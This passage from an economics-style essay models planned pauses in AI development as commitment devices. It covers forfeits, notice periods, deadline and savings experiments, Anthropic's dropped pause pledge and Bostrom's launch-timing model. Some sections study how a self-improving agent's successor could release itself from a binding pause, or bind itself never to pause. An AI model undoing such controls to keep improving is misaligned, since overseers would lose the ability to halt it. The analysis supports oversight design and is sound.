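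*Commitment vs. Flexibility* also concludes that with only two possible needs, the best plan never wastes resources on penalties. Ambrus and Egorov correct this in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showing that the best plan can include waste. For example, suppose that pausing on the ladder loses 5 in nine climbs out of ten, but an emergency raises the loss to 15 in the tenth. Only the successor can tell which case it is in, and its present-bias factor is again 0.5.

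| Arrangement | What the successor does | Average gain over never pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete freedom | Never pauses | 0 |
| No option to skip | Always pauses | 2.75 |
| Forfeit of 0.7 for skipping | Pauses except in an emergency | About 3.3 |

The forfeit is large enough to overcome the successor's bias in an ordinary climb and small enough to accept in an emergency. The agent wastes 0.7 one time in ten, but avoids a pause that would have left it 6.25 worse off. This is the main advantage of a forfeit over removing the option, though the agent has to know roughly how strong the temptation will be to choose the right amount.

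Halac and Yared study the same trade-off for governments that are tempted to overspend. They note that a fiscal constitution can't prescribe a policy for every contingency, so it may be best to leave governments some discretion. A planned pause has the same limitation, even with conditions attached.

A compulsory delay is another compromise. Schelling observes that legislatures require more than one reading of a bill, and that the law imposes waiting periods before some decisions take effect. Suppose the successor may cancel its pause only by giving notice one period in advance. With a present-bias factor of 0.5, it values the pause at 1.875 and lets it stand. If it has learned that the risk of the next step is only 2%, it values the pause at −0.75 and cancels, as the planner would want. The delay removes the effect of present bias and keeps the flexibility except when news arrives too late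 for notice. But it works only against a temporary impulse, because a successor whose goals had changed permanently would give notice and cancel the pause one period later.

### Who binds the agent that sets the device?

An agent will set up one of these devices only if it wants to be bound at the time. A naive agent doesn't, because it expects its successor to pause anyway. A sophisticated agent with present bias wants to be bound, but the same bias affects how much it will give up for the device.

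Suppose each step takes one period, the present-bias factor is 0.5, and setting up a device that guarantees the pause causes an immediate loss of 1. At rung 1 the agent has a 95% chance of reaching rung 2, so it values the device at 0.5 × 0.95 × 3.75, or about 1.78, and sets it up. At rung 0 it would rather wait until rung 1, since a future loss counts for only half as much. If the loss were 2, the agent would never set up the device, even though an agent without present bias would accept a loss of up to 3.56 to do so at rung 1. By rung 2 it is too late, because the successor no longer wants the pause.

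The device must then survive until the pause is over. Schelling explains that a promise to oneself has no legal force because the person who receives a promise can always release the person who made it, and here they are the same person. Similarly, a successor can release itself from any device it controls, and it will do so if the cost of undoing the device is less than 0.625. The agent could add a second device to protect the first, but the successor might be able to undo that as well, and so on.

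This regress has to end in something that the successor can't undo or doesn't want to. That could be an irreversible change to the world, an outside party who refuses to release the agent, or a change of preferences that leaves the successor in favour of pausing. Schelling imagines contracts under which one party could not release the other, so that a clinic could hold a patient who demanded to leave. Someone would have to check whether a screaming patient only wanted cigarettes or had a more serious complaint. Whoever enforced the pause would similarly need a way to check whether a successor wanted to end it because it had discovered something or because it was impatient.

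Schelling also warns that the wrong self may act first. An agent eager to keep improving could use the same devices that hold a successor to a pause to hold it to a plan never to pause. An agent that doesn't value the pause even in advance has no reason to bind itself, so its designers would have to do it.

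## How have commitments to stop or pause fared in practice?

Economists have run experiments in which students, savers and smokers could restrict their own later choices. The experiments measured how many people want such commitment devices and how well the devices work. Outside these experiments, one AI developer pledged to pause its work and then withdrew the pledge. AI developers are more like the ladder's agent than the people in the experiments are, because they use their AI systems to help build the next ones. But there are few AI developers, and nobody can randomly assign some of them to pause.

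### Deadlines that people set for themselves

In 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch published what was for two decades the best-known experiment on self-imposed deadlines. They reported giving 60 people three weeks to proofread three documents. Some had evenly spaced deadlines, some chose their own, and some had only a final one. Those with evenly spaced deadlines supposedly corrected an average of 136 errors, compared with 71 for those with only a final deadline. Self-set deadlines supposedly helped too, but less.

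These results no longer count as evidence. The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) had shown that 18 of the 20 people in the final-deadline group had exactly the same number of corrections as another participant on each of the three documents. People who did well on one document were also hardly more likely to do well on another. Wertenbroch says he never had the data for the published studies and accepts that much or all of it is false.

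In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 participants. About nine in ten of those who could set binding deadlines did so, placing their three deadlines an average of 11.6, 7.8 and 4.2 days before the final date. But neither self-set nor imposed deadlines had a significant effect on errors found, days late or earnings. Many participants never finished, and even the group with imposed deadlines handed in only 52% of its tasks.

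Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010), in *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, also found that regular deadlines didn't reduce procrastination on a long task. As Hyndman and Bisin describe the study, participants earned $95 if they logged 75 hours of studying in five weeks. Over 60% of those with only a final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had weekly targets.

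So people may want a commitment device that doesn't help them. In an earlier experiment with deadlines that allowed no late work, Hyndman and Bisin found that people did worse with deadlines than without them. They think participants put off the work until a deadline was close, then found they had misjudged how hard it was. A planned pause could fail in the same way. An agent that has promised to test itself at rung 2, but puts off building the test until it gets there, may have no test ready to run.

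### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

Devices that restrict access to money have done better. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines that offered 710 randomly chosen clients a new savings account. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, but clients couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account had no benefit besides this restriction, yet 202 clients, or 28%, opened one. Women whose answers in an earlier survey suggested present bias were more likely to open one.

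After a year, the average balance of clients offered the account had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than the control group's. This was about 80% of what they had held before, but it was significant only at the 10% level. Their average balance also didn't differ reliably from that of a third group, whom the bank had only encouraged to save. The evidence is stronger that the offer led more people to increase their savings. Clients offered the account were 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to increase their savings by at least a fifth, and 6 points more likely than the group that was only encouraged.

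The account restricted withdrawals but didn't require further deposits, and half the accounts never grew beyond the opening deposit. Clients who had saved seemed content with the restriction, since they renewed 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date within the year. The contract also allowed early withdrawal for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away, if the client could document it. After six months, nobody had used these exceptions. An agent worried about unforeseen discoveries might similarly allow narrow exceptions to its pause and have someone else check them.

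*When Commitment Fails* reports a later Philippine trial in which clients agreed to fixed instalments and chose their own penalty for missing them. Offering the product greatly increased average bank savings. J-PAL (2021), a research network, reviewed twelve randomized trials of such savings products and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a forfeit for failing to quit smoking. The same bank offered 781 smokers an account in which they could deposit money for six months. Those who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back, and the rest forfeited it to charity. Only 83 people (11%) signed up. They deposited an average of about 550 pesos over the six months, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

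The important test was a surprise one six months later, when no money was at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those in the control group, of whom roughly 9% to 15% had quit. The temporary device therefore seems to have had a lasting effect, which is encouraging for a planned pause, because a pause has to hold only until the test is over.

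The contracts may not account for the whole effect, however. In the largest wave of the trial, the bank made the offer to 515 smokers and 49 signed. If everyone who missed the surprise test was still smoking, about 59 of the 515 had quit, roughly 15 more than the control group's rate would predict. Only nine of those who quit had signed a contract, so even if none of the nine would have quit otherwise, the contracts explain less than two thirds of the difference. Giné and colleagues suggest that the offer alone might have encouraged some people to quit. The difference in this wave could also be due to chance.

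Two thirds of the people who signed failed the first test and lost their deposits. Those who failed had made about seven payments on average, while those who passed had made about 21. This fits the earlier point that a forfeit slightly too small is worse than none, since these smokers lost the money and went on smoking. But they may have made fewer payments because they had already given up on quitting.

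### Why few people pay to be bound

Strotz's theory suggests that people who foresee their own weakness should want commitment devices, but markets offer few. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, gives three reasons.

Commitment takes away flexibility, which can cost a person more than procrastination does. Suppose a task will cost someone anything from $0 to $40, depending on how busy she is that day, and each day of delay costs her another $5. Her present-bias factor is 0.7, meaning she gives future costs 70% of the weight she gives immediate ones. Without a commitment, she waits for a day when the task costs less than about $15, and her average total cost is about $16. With perfect self-control, she would do it on the first day it cost less than $20, for an average total of $15. A contract to do it on the first day, however busy she was, would cost her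 $20 on average. Procrastination therefore costs her about $1, and the contract would cost her about $4 more than procrastinating.

People also underestimate their own bias, so they expect a commitment device to help less than it would. Setting one up takes time or money, and in Laibson's calculations a set-up cost of $5 removes most of the remaining demand.

An agent on the ladder might decline a commitment device for any of these reasons, so its failure to bind itself is weak evidence that it never meant to pause. An agent's wanting a device is also weak evidence that the device will work.

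Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, points out that people accept many restrictions when they come with something else. Employers set working hours and interim deadlines, and universities set attendance rules, though neither advertises them. People join because earlier members did well, so they don't need to know they have a problem with self-control. A naive agent could benefit in the same way if it chose its successor's design by how well similar designs had performed. It might then pick a design that keeps its pauses, even if it never predicted that it would otherwise skip them.

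### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and listed the safeguards the company would need at each one. It implied that Anthropic would pause development or deployment if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, even if nobody else paused. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped this implied pledge. The list of safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, and the company promised to publish reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals.

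*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the employee who led the revision, gives rivals' conduct as one of the reasons. The employee thinks it is a bad idea for a responsible developer to slow down alone, because some companies close behind would treat this as an opportunity.

Another reason is that the company couldn't have met its own conditions in time. The next thresholds seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought they had a reasonable probability of crossing those thresholds within two years. The lead drafter saw no plausible way to reach that level of security so soon without a pause that might last for years.

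The pledge also assumed that tests would show when a model became dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that one type of risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work, including a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The lead drafter expects this uncertainty to last a long time and doubts that a company that paused because of it would persuade anyone else to act.

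Finally, the lead drafter felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because under the pledge, finding that it had would have been so damaging to the company. The lead drafter doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result. But the danger is serious for any planned pause, because the party that runs the test is often the one that would rather continue. On the ladder, a test that passed more than about 43% of unsafe steps would no longer be worth the 5 it loses.

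The essay discusses several objections to the change. Critics think that companies will do the wrong thing when it matters unless they have made strict commitments, because vague policies make it easier to rationalize. They also worry that the first company to give up such a pledge will encourage others to do the same, and that regulators will take safety promises less seriously. Some ask why Anthropic didn't keep the pledge until it had to act on it.

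The lead drafter replies that the pledge was already misleading, because no leading company would have paused for long on its own. The drafter adds that dropping it at the last moment would have sent a worse signal, and that in the meantime it was distorting the company's work every day. The first point supports much of the critics' case. If nobody would have kept the pledge, it was never binding, so we can learn little from its removal about how a binding commitment would fare.

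### Which reason for refusing was it?

The argument about rivals concerns a problem between agents, which even a company with perfectly stable preferences could face. Suppose two developers have each reached rung 2, where the test is worth 8.75. Each loses 5 if both pause, but a developer that pauses alone loses 9. A developer that continues while the other pauses gains an advantage worth 4.5.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
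|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3.75 | −0.25 |
| Developer continues | 4.5 | 0 |

These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma like the one described earlier. If getting ahead were worth only 2, each would pause as long as it was sure the other would too, and reliable information might be enough for both to pause.

The lead drafter denies that AI developers are now in a prisoner's dilemma. One reason may be that some rivals place little value on the test. A rival that valued it at 3 would lose 2 even from a joint pause, so it would have no reason to agree to these terms. Against such a rival, a developer that pauses alone loses 0.25 and gains nothing from having promised to pause.

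This supports dropping an unconditional pledge, but a developer could still promise to pause if its rivals verifiably paused too. The lead drafter would prefer that Anthropic not press on with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible, but this preference is not a pledge.

Rivals' conduct was also foreseeable. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed policies of this kind in 2023, it suggested an exception that would let a developer continue if others' progress posed unacceptable risks and the developer had tried everything else. The developer would have to admit that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic likewise warned in its policy that it might revise key commitments if others didn't make similar ones. Since the plan already covered this situation, rivals' conduct can't fully explain why Anthropic dropped the pledge instead of invoking the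 exception.

The grey zone explains more, because METR's clause assumed that a developer would know when the danger was immediate and could say so. If the evidence never becomes that clear, the clause is hard to use. In that case, the original plan was partly a mistake and partly overtaken by unforeseen information, which fits the lead drafter's view that the revision mainly corrected design flaws.

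Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause as the thresholds came closer, but before a pause was due. Present bias turns an agent against a pause only once it is due, so the decision points to a reason that also applies earlier, such as rivals, a flaw in the plan or a lasting change in goals. Outsiders can't rule out a change in goals, because a company that has grown may care more about its business than it did when it made the pledge. The lead drafter, however, claims to value business goals only as far as balancing them helps to reduce risk.

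### A six-week delay and a fourteen-day wait

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down without having promised to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who leads the company, announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

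He still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he wants developers to slow down enough to work safely, and proposes laws that include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

The delay is consistent with the February argument about rivals, because what a developer loses by pausing alone depends on the length of the pause. Six weeks gives competitors far less time to catch up than the years that the old safeguards might have required. Present bias is also hard to square with the announcement, since it would lead a company to promise pauses and then skip them. But a short delay that a company chooses for itself is only a mild test of its resolve, and in early December 2026 this one was still weeks from finishing.

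The 14-day wait is closer to a planned pause on the ladder. It begins at a stated point, when a new model is ready, and it interrupts the process in which one model helps build the next. Its value depends on what the company does in those two weeks and whether a bad result would make it wait longer. Calling the wait an experiment leaves the company free to drop it, which is sensible if nobody yet knows how useful such a wait is. But it also means the company is relying on its later judgement, as it did when it gave up the pledge.

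### Fast development, then a brief pause

Bostrom's work on the timing of superintelligence supports moving quickly to a system capable of almost any intellectual task, then pausing briefly before releasing it fully. He considers only the interests of people alive today. His basic model assumes a life expectancy of 40 years without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one, as in his comparison of launching with pausing discussed earlier.

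Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Let r be the present risk that a launch would kill everyone, and k the proportional rate at which safety work reduces it each year. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile when

1,400kr + 1 > 35(1 − r)

Both sides are in years of life per year of waiting. The left side is the gain from a safer launch, plus the year people live while waiting. On the right, 35 is one fortieth of 1,400, because one person in 40 dies each year and misses the long life a successful launch would have brought.

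The best time to launch is therefore when r has fallen to 34/(1,400k + 35). If the risk halves at regular intervals, this gives the following waits.

| Time for the risk to halve | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 62% | None | None |
| 5 years | 15% | 2.2 years | 8.8 years |
| 1 year | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
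| 1 month | 0.3% | 6 months | 7 months |

Bostrom also finds that waits are longest at intermediate rates of progress, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes it brief.

His argument for a pause late in development assumes that the rate of safety progress changes over time. Before the finished system exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, so safety improves at a moderate rate. Once they have the system itself, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of slower but still fast progress, then several years at roughly the earlier rate, and very little after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years. If the developers can also run safety tests, the best policy is usually to launch within a year or two, and to wait longer if the system keeps failing.

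He adds that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. His model suggests this could happen, for example, if a pause comes before the system is finished, because such a pause leads to as many deaths per year as a later one but improves safety less.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Bostrom leaves out future generations, and notes his earlier finding that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count. He also assumes a very large benefit. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, and the risk started at 20% and halved every five years, the best wait would be 9.9 years instead of 2.2. Nobody has measured how quickly safety work reduces the risk, and the burst of progress that makes a late pause attractive is a conjecture. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban, regard disaster as almost certain.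 If the risk is extremely high and safety work barely reduces it, then under Bostrom's model, too, it is best never to launch. Even people who accept the model may disagree about timing, since the old and the ill have more to lose by waiting than the young and healthy.

### Would the pause survive the arrival?

In the basic model, the actor would still want to pause when the time came, because the rule for waiting depends on the present risk and on what people stand to gain or lose from now on, not on when the plan was made. Discounting at a constant rate doesn't change this, for the reason Strotz gave. A refusal would have to come from something outside the model.

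One possible explanation is that the planner and the party in control are different. The model's planner weighs the interests of everyone alive, but a company's leaders may make the decision. Suppose a company on the ladder bears the full loss of 5 from pausing but only part of the 8.75 in harm that the test prevents. It will refuse the pause if its share of that harm is below 5/8.75, or about 57%. This is the same threshold as for present bias, but the company isn't impatient, and it would refuse the same pause even if it were offered a year ahead. The remedy is therefore to make the company answerable for more of the harm.

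The plan is also dangerous if the actor carries out only its first half. Suppose hurrying produces a finished system with a 40% risk of disaster, while taking five years longer lowers the risk to 20%. In both cases, a six-month pause after the system is finished would halve the risk every month. With Bostrom's death rate of one in 40 a year, the following shares of people alive today would live to see a successful launch.

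| | Pause kept | Pause refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry | 98% | 60% |
| Go five years slower | 87% | 71% |

Hurrying is much the better plan if the actor will keep the pause, but the worse plan if it won't. If hurrying doesn't change the chance that the actor keeps the pause, it is better only when that chance is above about 48%. But hurrying may lower the chance. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A developer that races to the finished system may therefore arrive with its rivals closer behind, and have a stronger reason to skip the pause that was supposed to justify the race.
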